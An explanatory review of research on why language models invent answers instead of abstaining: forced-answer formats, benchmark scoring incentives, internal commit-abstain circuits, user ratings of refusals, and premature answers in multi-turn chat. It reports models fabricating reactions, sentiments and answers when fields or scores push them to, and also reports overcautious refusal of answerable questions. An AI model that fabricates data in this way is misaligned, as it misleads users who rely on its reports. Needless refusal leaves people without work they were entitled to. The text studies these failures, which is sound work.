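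In 1998, Ackil and Zaragoza ran an experiment that came closer to confabulation than a wrong guess in a quiz does. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes it in a review of the research that followed. Children and college students watched nine minutes of a film called *Looking for Miracles*, and an interviewer then asked them about details that weren't in it. One group had to answer every question, guessing when in doubt, while the other was told to answer only when certain. After a delay, the participants had to say whether they had seen each detail in the film or only talked about it in the interview. People in the first group came to remember seeing things they had made up. In a later study, this happened more often if the interviewer had responded to the invented answer with "That's right".

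Riesthuis and colleagues combined 12 such studies, with 1,387 participants. On average, forced invention raised the number of false memories by 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.00). The effect varied a lot between studies. In those that compared different groups of people, it was only 0.32, and the interval included zero. Some of the effect may also come from the questions rather than from having to answer them. For example, "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies that there was a logo.

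In some of these studies, a second group could say "I don't know" but sometimes invented an answer anyway. Those who did were more likely to repeat their inventions later than people who'd had no choice. This makes sense if people who are free to decline invent an answer mainly when it feels like a real memory. People who are forced to answer more often give answers they never believed, and an interviewer can find that out by asking how sure they are.

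### One question in three formats

Developers often want a model's output in a form that another program can read, so they write a schema listing the fields the model must fill and the values each field accepts. The model then replies in JSON, a plain-text notation for such fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* describes a feature that guarantees the output will follow the schema, so that developers needn't "worry about the model omitting a required key". If a sentiment field accepts only "positive", "negative" and "mixed", the guarantee also means the model can't fill it with "I can't tell".

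Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested what models do with such a field when they have nothing to put in it. Usman, an independent researcher who published the results in July 2026, built 40 social media posts with a count of likes and replies (12,400 likes and 870 replies, for example) but without the text of any reply. Thirteen models then had to describe how people were reacting. The posts and the question stayed the same, and only the format of the answer changed:

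- **Prose:** the model wrote two to four sentences.
- **Escape option:** the model filled in a JSON form in which it could answer "insufficient evidence" or leave a field empty.
- **Required fields:** the model had to pick a sentiment from a fixed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction.

Any specific claim about what people thought or said counted as invention. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model invented something, starting with the model that did so least often in prose. There were 40 trials per cell, except that Opus 4.8 had 53 with each of the two forms.

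| Model | Prose | Escape option | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
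| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. In prose, it described a reaction in one of 40 trials and otherwise pointed out that it had no replies to go on. It never invented anything when it had the escape option, but with required fields it invented a reaction every time, for example reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never received. The 95% intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields, so chance can't explain the difference, even with only 40 trials.

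Usman concludes that "the form itself causes hallucination". That is hard to dispute for GPT-5.5, but most of the other models were already inventing reactions without a form. The nine open-weight models (all except GPT-5.5 and the Claude models) invented a reaction in 91% of prose trials on average, so required fields could raise that average by only nine points. Ten of the thirteen models reached 100% with required fields, but only two of those ten, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 e4B, rose more than 20 points from their rate in prose.

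The escape option helped even fewer models. GPT-5.5 used it every time and Opus 4.8 nearly every time, but most of the open-weight models invented something in at least 92% of trials. Usman writes that all nine ignored the option, which is slightly too strong, because Gemma 4 26B used it in 40% of trials and invented less than it had in prose.

The prose figures are the least certain part of the table. A program checked the forms, but another language model judged the prose, and a second judge agreed with it 93% of the time. What counts as invention is also debatable. A post with 12,400 likes has probably pleased some people, so a model that writes "people seem to like this" is drawing a weak inference from real evidence. The like count is not evidence for three themes or a made-up comment.

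#### Removing the chance to refuse

A model given a schema in its prompt can still write a refusal instead. Usman prevented this for five of the open-weight models with constrained decoding, in which the software rules out every token that would break the schema before it picks the next one. The five models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials without an escape option, and in all trials with one.

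Across roughly 200 trials with the escape option, no model used it for the sentiment, the themes or the sample reaction. Two models used it 12 times for a fourth field, the level of controversy. Usman takes this to mean that the models had noticed the option but wouldn't use it where that meant giving up an answer. The results fit equally well with "insufficient evidence" being a more likely continuation for controversy, since a high number of likes suggests a positive sentiment but is little help in judging controversy.

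A sixth model, Gemma 4 e4B, returned nothing in 35 of 40 trials. Usman attributed this to a software fault rather than honest silence and excluded the model, because it also returned nothing when the replies were there to read.

The constrained test leaves out GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. The five models it includes had invented reactions in at least 82% of prose trials, so the test confirms that they will fill in a form but can't show whether a form changes the behavior of a model that is honest in prose.

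Usman also told six models not to infer sentiment, with ten trials each. When the output had required fields, the instruction made no difference to four of them, including GPT-5.5. Phi-4 stopped inventing and left every field empty, and Opus 4.8 refrained from inferring sentiment with or without the instruction. In an earlier version of the task, the same instruction had cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. A developer who relies on such an instruction in a chat product could lose its protection by switching to a form with required fields.

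### Models that refuse the form

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0% with required fields because in all 40 trials it wrote a paragraph explaining why it couldn't fill them in honestly. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials. The refusals were correct, but a program that expects JSON can't read a paragraph and would treat it as a crash. Of the combinations Usman tested on the posts, only GPT-5.5 with the escape option produced no invented data and no broken output.

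Oddly, Haiku invented a reaction in more than half of the prose trials, where it could write anything, but never with the strictest form. Perhaps the demand for a sample reaction made it more obvious that there were no replies, in which case a stricter demand can sometimes make a model more honest.

Usman repeated the experiment with 20 customer support tickets on GPT-5.5 and the three Claude models. Each ticket listed details such as the length of the call and the customer's earlier contacts, but in place of the customer's words it had a note that nobody had transcribed the call. The form had fields for the customer's sentiment, main complaints and a representative quote. As before, GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or with the escape option, but it invented something in every trial with required fields.

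The Claude models invented nothing in any format. With required fields, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON but used its own fields, a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. Usman suggests training models to refuse this way, because a program can at least read the reason. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the refusals didn't come from a general reluctance to use the form.

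Sonnet 4.6 is the most striking of the four because it described the reactions of an unseen crowd in 90% of trials but never described an unheard customer. Usman suspects that safety training treats inventing one person's words as more harmful than summarizing a crowd's reactions. The request for an exact quote may also have made the problem obvious. Either way, a model's honesty on one form of request doesn't reliably predict its honesty on another.

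### Pressure from the wording

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, August 2026) describes a test whose inputs held even less information than the posts in PhantomFill, which included likes. The test used recordings of 51 people who had each held a hand in cold or warm water while reading out scripted sentences such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks." The sentences came in random order and had nothing to do with pain, so a transcript can't show how much pain the speaker was in.

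De and Pavuluri checked this with a simple statistical classifier. It scored 0.62 at detecting pain from the sound of the voice, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and 0.49 from the words alone.

They then asked seven models to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10 from the transcript. The models replied in JSON, with fields for the score (which they could leave empty), for abstaining and for their confidence. Six of the seven abstained on at least 99% of the 163 transcripts. The seventh, Llama 3.1 8B, abstained on 91%, but on only 58% when the prompt didn't mention that abstaining was acceptable. In other recordings, where the speaker said the number aloud, all seven models extracted it at least 94% of the time.

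Next, De and Pavuluri pressured the models to answer. In one prompt, they wrote that a physician needed a rating immediately and that "Refusing or abstaining is not an option in this workflow". Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with a score and a stated confidence of at least 0.7 in 53% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 76%. No other model did so in more than 15%. One transcript read "10 inches", and a model gave it a pain score of 10 with full confidence.

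The paper describes these as forced answers, but a model could still have used the field for abstaining. All the pressure came from the wording, and the exact wording mattered a great deal. GPT-5.2 abstained in 18% of trials with one version of the physician's request and in all of them with another. A test that used only the first version would have made the model look far less reliable than it was.

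When GPT-5.2 did give a score, its average confidence was only 0.27. Reporting low confidence is a more honest way to comply, much like the Haifa students' low estimates for their guesses. But it protects a patient only if someone looks at the confidence field. If a hospital's software stores only the score, the guess will look like any other rating.

Some models were in both experiments and behaved very differently in each. Llama 3.1 8B invented a reaction in every PhantomFill trial that offered the escape option, but abstained on most of the pain transcripts. Sonnet 4.6 invented one in 90% of those trials but abstained on every transcript. Both experiments used JSON and allowed an honest reply, so neither the format nor a general inability to abstain explains the difference. More likely, the models guessed when the input contained something to guess from, such as likes, and when nobody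 had told them that abstaining was fine.

### What a chat message demands

A model can reply to a chat message with "I don't know", whereas a required field with a fixed list of values forces it to give an answer, because every value on the list is a claim.

GPT-5.5 showed the difference within a single form when it filled in the support tickets. It had to pick the customer's sentiment from a list, and it invented one in all 20 trials, typically reporting that a customer with a high-priority ticket and three earlier contacts was "frustrated". The field for a quote accepted any text. There it wrote that no quote was available, and it didn't make up a quote in any of the 20 trials. The list of complaints came out in between, with inventions in 3. (Usman's abstract says that the model "quotes customers it never heard", which these results contradict.)

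Like the field for a quote, a chat message has room for a disclaimer, a question or an admission of ignorance, so the chat format can't force a model to invent something the way a fixed list can. But invention isn't rare in prose, so having room for honesty isn't enough to prevent it.

The prose column of the PhantomFill table shows that models often invent reactions even when they can write whatever they like. All thirteen models received the same posts and the same question. Opus 4.8 never invented a reaction, while Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, did so in 98% of trials, and three of the open-weight models did so every time. Having to write a message is therefore not enough to cause invention, nor is freedom to write anything enough to prevent it.

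Usman attributes the difference to training and points out that the smallest Claude model was more honest than the mid-sized one. This is plausible, but it rests on three models whose training Anthropic hasn't described in enough detail to check. The experiment also didn't let any model decline to reply. Even in prose, the models had to write two to four sentences, which may have made some of them more likely to guess. Testing this would require giving the same models the same posts with the option to return nothing.

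Permission to abstain can change a model's behavior in plain text as well. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, gave three older OpenAI models 100 questions with no supporting text. By default, none abstained. When the prompt told them to abstain if they lacked evidence, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini abstained every time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62% of the time. Hintsanen counted every reply that didn't begin with "ABSTAIN" as a hallucination, including correct answers from memory and "I don't know". The figures therefore show how much one instruction can change a model's replies, but not how often the models made things up.

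The exact percentages in PhantomFill deserve little weight. They come from one author's tests, which used 10 to 53 trials at a time and inputs the author constructed, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. The argument depends on the spread from 0% to 100% under identical conditions, so a single wrong prose rate would matter little. Something other than the format must explain why so many models guess when they could write "I don't know". One possibility is training that scores a lucky guess above an admission of ignorance.

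## Why do models guess when "I don't know" would do?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn.

The chat format allowed the model to answer "I don't know", and the prompt had practically asked for that answer. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to two stages of development. A model picks up the tendency when it learns to imitate text, and the tests that developers use afterwards reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

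### Facts that appear only once

A base model learns spelling easily because the same patterns recur throughout its training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't seen. But it has still learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, and it can complete such a sentence with any date.

The 2025 paper turns this into a theorem by comparing writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes true statements with an equal number of random, plausible errors, and uses the model to sort them by whether it gives each one a probability above a fixed cutoff. Let *m* be the share of statements that end up in the wrong pile, and *e* the share of the model's own output that is false. Then

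*e* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

where |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities are calibrated. Both terms are small for birthdays. Each correct date has 364 wrong ones, and ordinary pretraining pushes δ toward zero. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones at all, *m* is close to one half, and nearly everything it writes about them is false.

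A related result is that, as a rule of thumb, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text contains no errors and many examples of people saying "I don't know".

The theorem covers base models, and it doesn't rule out a system that never invents anything. A program could do this by answering a fixed list of questions and saying "I don't know" to everything else. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary of the paper, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Developers train base models further to turn them into chat models, partly to reduce invention, which leaves the question of why chat models still guess so much.

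### What a guess earns

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −*k* for a wrong answer. A model whose best guess has a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points from guessing. This is more than it would get for "I don't know" only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*).

If mistakes carry no penalty (*k* = 0), a model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing, which beats abstaining. If a mistake loses 3 points, guessing scores 0.3 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.8 on average, and the model should guess only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2; the later version gives 3.) With the ten-shekel penalty in Koriat and Goldsmith's quiz, a guess was worth making only if it was more than 91% likely to be right.

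When wrong answers carry no penalty, the confidence threshold for guessing is zero and abstaining never scores better than guessing, because even a very unlikely guess might be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined mark every answer as either right or wrong. Those nine also give no credit for asking what the user meant, and an empty reply would get the same zero as a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer containing invented details.

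Ranking models by accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, can put a model ahead of one that makes far fewer errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. Yet o4-mini's accuracy was slightly higher.

The arithmetic shows that a developer who wants a high score should want a model that guesses, but not how much of today's guessing comes from that incentive. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize these scores throughout development, for example when they choose training data or decide which version to release. That is very plausible, but neither paper tests it directly by training the same model twice, with and without a penalty for errors.

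### Telling the model how it will be scored

The 2026 paper tests, in a stylized way, whether the usual scores would give developers an incentive to adopt a simple method for reducing invention. In this method, the model answers each question twice, then judges whether its answers agree. If they don't, it abstains.

The paper reports accuracy and also a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. From these two figures one can work out roughly how each model divided its SimpleQA replies, in percent:

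| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 1 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 7 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 4 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 33 | 34 | 20 |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds but also lowered its accuracy by 7 points, so a team judged on accuracy would drop the check. Opus 4.5 looks like the weakest of the four models on accuracy, and it is also the only one that abstained often.

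Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. Several human exams already do something similar, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges. When the models learned that a mistake would cost as much as a right answer earned, GPT-5's net score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. So the models can adjust to the stakes, at least a little. The consistency check now improved the score of all four models at every penalty, including zero. (At zero the comparison is a bit generous, because there the check picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining.)

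Stating the rule didn't fix the problem. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model chose to give were wrong, although the rule made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Either the models badly overestimated their chances, or they kept guessing out of a habit from training despite the instruction. Changing the incentive in the prompt can't distinguish between these explanations.

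### A warning that arrives too late

One way to separate them is to look inside a model for a signal that a question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) did this with ten open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using three sets of questions that each included answerable and unanswerable ones. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, and others come with a text that lacks the necessary fact.

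Their measure uses the scores that a model assigns to possible tokens just before it writes its first one. They collected the tokens that open phrases such as "I don't know" or "Insufficient evidence", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

Δ = (score of the best answering token) − (score of the best abstaining token)

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans toward answering, and if it is negative, toward abstaining. The sign matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases. (By this definition the end-of-turn token counts as an answer, so the measure has no place for silence.)

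The margin did help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But on 27% of the unanswerable questions the margin was zero or more, meaning the models leaned toward answering. That share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma.

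Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that set the margin. A language model consists of layers, and each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a block called an MLP, which processes each position separately. The margin is approximately a sum of contributions from all these parts, and the researchers located the important ones in three steps:

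1. They attached an adjustable gate to every part, able to scale its output between 0 and 1, and left the model's own weights alone. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. They continued the tuning with added pressure to close every gate. A part whose gate stayed open anyway counted as promoting commitment.
3. Starting again from the first step, they added pressure to open every gate. A part whose gate stayed closed anyway counted as promoting abstention.

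Most gates shifted with the pressure. The parts that did not, a median of 5.2% of each model, make up what the paper calls the commit-abstain circuit. Within it, the parts that promote commitment tend to be in earlier layers. On a typical unanswerable question, support for answering builds through the first 80% of the layers. The parts that promote abstention counteract it only after that, and often too weakly. Even when the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention parts by 1,000, many wrong commitments remained.

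The paper concludes that these models fail at control rather than knowledge, since the information that a question is unanswerable is already present. But I would expect a model with a simple bias toward answering to abstain rarely, and these models abstained even on 32% of the questions that had an answer. The picture of two opposed forces is also too simple. Removing the parts that promote commitment made the models answer more often, apparently because those parts also help distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

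The circuit is still useful in practice. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the contributions of the circuit's parts, whether the model should answer. It was right on 81.4% of questions, 12.2 percentage points more than the sign of the margin alone. A similar network that used randomly chosen parts gained almost nothing, so the choice of parts matters. The best existing detector, which uses far more of the model's activity, reached about 79%.

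Most of the improvement came from a drop in wrongful abstentions, from 32% to 12.7%. The published rates imply that wrongful answers fell much less, from about 30% of the unanswerable test questions to about 25%. A developer who cared mainly about preventing made-up answers could set a stricter cutoff, but the models would then refuse more questions.

### The same questions, very different rates

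AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, is the usual baseline for this problem. It tests models on questions they shouldn't answer. Even the leading models of the time struggled to abstain appropriately, according to *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Nguyen and colleagues cite AbstentionBench and two other benchmarks as evidence that neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably helps.

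Other benchmarks show that models can also easily refuse too often. On a factual test in HalluLens, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 was the least likely to invent facts when it answered, but it refused 57% of the questions it should have answered.

Newer models differ enormously in how often they guess. The firm Artificial Analysis runs a test of 3,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't get right, which also include partial answers and refusals. It shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't produce the right one. The firm published these rates in late 2026:

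| Model | Hallucination rate (%) | Month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59 | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50 | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11 | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | October |

As with the prose replies in PhantomFill, the requirement to reply can't explain why one model guesses about fifteen times as often as another, because all the models share it. It could still raise every model's rate, but Argon's 4% suggests that the increase can be very small. Training is the most likely source of the difference, although the companies haven't published enough to show which part of training is responsible.

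Earlier Gemini models support this. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% on the same benchmark, as *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its successor's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, which puts it at about 50%. Users typed messages and got replies in the same way throughout. (Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so the older rates aren't strictly comparable with those in the table.)

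A model can have a low hallucination rate without being good. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a rate of 8%, and a model that refused every question would score 0%. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so Claude Fable 5.2 must answer about 12 of every 100 questions wrong. Since it doesn't get 21 of every 100 right, its hallucination rate is 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. It guesses about as readily as GPT-6.2 Astra, but on fewer questions because it gets more right.

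The amount of reasoning may matter too. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 4% on medium effort, compared with the 11% reported for high effort. This single comparison is weak evidence, but it fits the earlier finding that longer reasoning doesn't stop models from guessing.

#### A leaderboard that charges for mistakes

When the test was new, Gemini 3 Pro led it with a net score of 13 despite its 88% rate, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. A net score applies a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

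The firm now also counts guessing in its overall ranking of models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and the avoidance of wrong answers a weight of 5%. If a model gets 50 of every 100 questions right and abstains on the others, one more right answer adds 0.1 points to its overall score and one wrong answer subtracts 0.1, so again it should guess only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If a model gets 80 right, a wrong answer subtracts 0.25 points, because it is one of only 20 questions the model didn't get right, and the chance needed to justify a guess rises to about 71%.

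This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a penalty inside a score that companies care about, but the penalty is still a small part of the ranking. A refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, makes up 10% of the ranking, and "I don't know" earns no points on it.

### What users reward

A developer who ignored every leaderboard would still get feedback from users. Nahar and colleagues showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions with prepared AI replies, some correct and some containing invented facts. Depending on the group, none, two or four of the replies were refusals, worded "I'm unable to answer that question" with or without a reason. Participants rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5.

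Correct answers got the highest satisfaction ratings, wrong answers came second and refusals last. Right answers beat wrong ones by only about 0.75 points, while answers of either kind beat refusals by about 1.94. If the scoring rule gives a refusal 0 and a correct answer 1, a wrong answer earns roughly 0.7. A model trained to maximize this kind of satisfaction should guess even when it is certain to be wrong. By contrast, OpenAI's published guidance, as Kalai and colleagues summarize it, ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

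The study describes participants as preferring wrong answers "despite recognizing hallucinations as less accurate", which is true but easy to read too much into. They rated the accuracy of all answers at 3.5 out of 5 on average, and wrong answers only about 0.8 points below right ones, so the wrong answers must have averaged about 3.1, above the middle of the scale. Participants were mostly rating answers they half believed, and they faced no consequences for believing a false one. The questions also came from a benchmark of common misconceptions, where a refusal may look odd because the answer is easy to find.

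Giving a reason for refusing, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 when the system refused twice, but made no clear difference when it refused four times. Refusing also didn't lead participants to think the system's other answers were more accurate than those of a system that never refused.

Two to four refusals in 18 replies annoyed people at the time, but when participants rated the system as a whole at the end, the groups didn't differ significantly. The exception was participants who most disliked uncertainty, who preferred the system that always answered.

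This matters for training because reward models learn from judgments of single replies. Nahar and colleagues warn that a model trained on such judgments may learn that guessing earns more reward than abstaining. They didn't test this by training a model, and their participants rated replies one at a time instead of choosing between two. If the warning is right, developers who ask users to judge each reply record their irritation at a refusal but miss the more forgiving opinion they hold by the end.

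## Do models answer before they have enough information?

People often leave something out of their first message. Someone might ask a chatbot how much paint to buy and mention the size of the room only in the next message. If the model has already said "five liters", it has given a premature answer, meaning a full answer that comes before the user has supplied the information it depends on. This is a kind of false closure, since the model treats the request as complete while the user is still explaining it. Of the kinds of false closure, it is the most clearly tied to multi-turn chat, because a later message shows that the answer came too soon. The user knows the missing fact and would probably give it if asked.

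The chat format gives the model a turn before the user has finished providing information, but the model could use that turn to ask a clarifying question, such as "How big is the room?", instead of answering.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when a model receives a task one piece at a time. They took 600 single-instruction tasks, such as school maths problems, short programs and database queries, and split each into "shards". The first shard states the general goal, and each later one adds a detail. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. The researchers didn't tell the model under test that more details would follow. On tasks with a right answer, the conversation continued until the model got it right or the shards ran out, so the model could still correct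 an early mistake.

For comparison, the models also received each task as the original instruction and as a bullet list of all the shards in one message. They scored 95% as well with the list as with the original, so splitting the instruction had lost little information. With one shard per message, they scored 39% lower than with the original, averaged over 15 models and six kinds of task. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 94 to 68 points out of 100 on maths and from 94 to 42 on database queries. Stronger models lost about as much as weaker ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better.

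Most of the drop in performance came from lower reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran every task ten times, and the score near the top of the ten runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but their success on a given attempt depended largely on luck. With random sampling turned off, the gap was still about 30 points.

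In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours.

Suppose a user spreads this problem over four messages and the model starts answering after the first. The first message asks how long Jay will need to get 60 snowballs ready. The model assumes that he makes one a minute and takes a ten-minute break, so it answers 70 minutes. The second message says that the snowballs are for a fight with his sister, and the model repeats its answer. The third says that he makes 20 an hour. The model corrects the rate but keeps the break, which gives 3 hours and 10 minutes. The fourth gives the rate at which the snowballs melt, and the model answers 5 hours and 10 minutes. This answer accounts for every fact the user gave, but it still includes the break that the model assumed.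 If the model had first asked how fast Jay works, it would not have added the break.

This conversation is invented, but Laban and Hayashi found signs of the same pattern in the conversations they studied. On programs, database queries and summaries, each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and the final attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the same tasks given in a single message. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the task came in a single message. They call this "answer bloat" and attribute it to models keeping parts of earlier attempts that no longer fit.

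### How much harm an early answer does

For the programming and maths tasks, Laban and Hayashi also sorted the conversations by when the model first tried to answer. (On the other four kinds of task, the models mostly tried on the first turn.) The average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, and rose steadily with later attempts to 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth.

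This doesn't prove that answering early causes failure, because nobody made the models wait. Conversations also ended as soon as the model was right, so if progress means the share of turns that took place, a model that succeeded on its first attempt would automatically land in the last group. Waiting didn't solve everything either, since the same models averaged about 80 on these two kinds of task when they had the whole instruction at once.

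In a further test, the simulated user repeated all the shards in one message after giving the last one. GPT-4o then had the same facts together as in the bullet list, but with the earlier conversation above them. It scored 76.6, compared with 59.1 without the repetition and 90.9 with the list alone. Repeating the facts therefore recovered slightly more than half of the loss, and the earlier conversation seems to account for the other 14 points.

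A model's earlier replies are part of the input for its next one. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations, replaced every earlier model reply with "Acknowledged" and had the model write its last reply again. They tested five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. Across 2,973 conversations, scores rose by an average of only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. One would expect a larger gain if models mainly went wrong by building on their own mistakes. But the average includes conversations that had gone well, and deleting a reply can delete useful work along with errors.

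Li and colleagues then picked 237 conversations in which the model had done clearly worse than with the full instruction, and replaced one reply at a time. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement raised the final score, although most replacements changed nothing. This figure overstates the effect a little, because each conversation had about six chances to improve and a rerun may succeed by luck. Li and colleagues also reran conversations without edits for one model, and the edited versions still did better. A model's early replies can therefore lower its final score, but in many conversations they make no difference.

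Models struggle to find such errors by themselves, but according to earlier work cited in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), they can often correct a mistake once someone tells them where it is. A user who notices the ten-minute break can probably get it removed by pointing it out.

### Do models know what to ask?

A model can ask a clarifying question instead of answering too early, but this helps only if it asks about the right thing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,251 problems for which the researchers know exactly which facts are missing. In the logic problems, a model gets some rules and some facts about Alice and must decide whether another statement about her is true. It can ask about one of her attributes per turn. The number of missing facts is the smallest number that would let the model decide, whatever those facts turned out to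 be.

The models nearly always noticed that something was missing. When asked how many facts they lacked, they said "none" in only 0.6% of cases. But with two facts missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. They had even more trouble picking the missing facts, and no model picked exactly the right ones in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts or 20% of those with three.

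Huang and colleagues mainly measure whether a model gathered enough information to determine the answer before giving one, because a model can also be right by luck. On logic problems with three facts missing, Qwen3-30B gathered enough information in 27.5% of cases but answered correctly in 61.8%. These problems have only two possible answers, so a random guess is right half the time. On a medical multiple-choice test, the same model was right in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from an incomplete description of the patient. Training that rewards only correct answers would therefore often reward answering too soon.

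In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave models logic problems with three missing facts. If a model tried to answer before asking its third question, they rejected the answer and required the model to ask another question.

| Model | Enough information (%) | With early answers rejected (%) | Average turns | With early answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.0 | 65.7 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
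| Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 53.2 | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.8 | 82.5 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.8 | 88.7 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

Only the two Qwen models changed by more than chance could explain. The figures measure whether the models had enough information, not whether their answers became more accurate. Even after at least three questions, Qwen3-30B had what it needed in just over half of the problems, so it was often asking about the wrong things. A rejection also signaled that the model didn't know enough yet, which may be why the number of turns rose. The weaker models often answered too soon even though the standard prompt already stated that the facts were insufficient and included the instruction "Do not guess - ask questions first."

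Some models instead keep asking questions after they have enough information. GPT-5 did this in 81.5% of the problems with three missing facts, though it gathered enough information in 95.5% of them. The order of questions can also matter. In problems based on medical guidelines, whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic determines which examination should come next. Models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate, even when they eventually gathered all the facts.

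### Asking at the right moment

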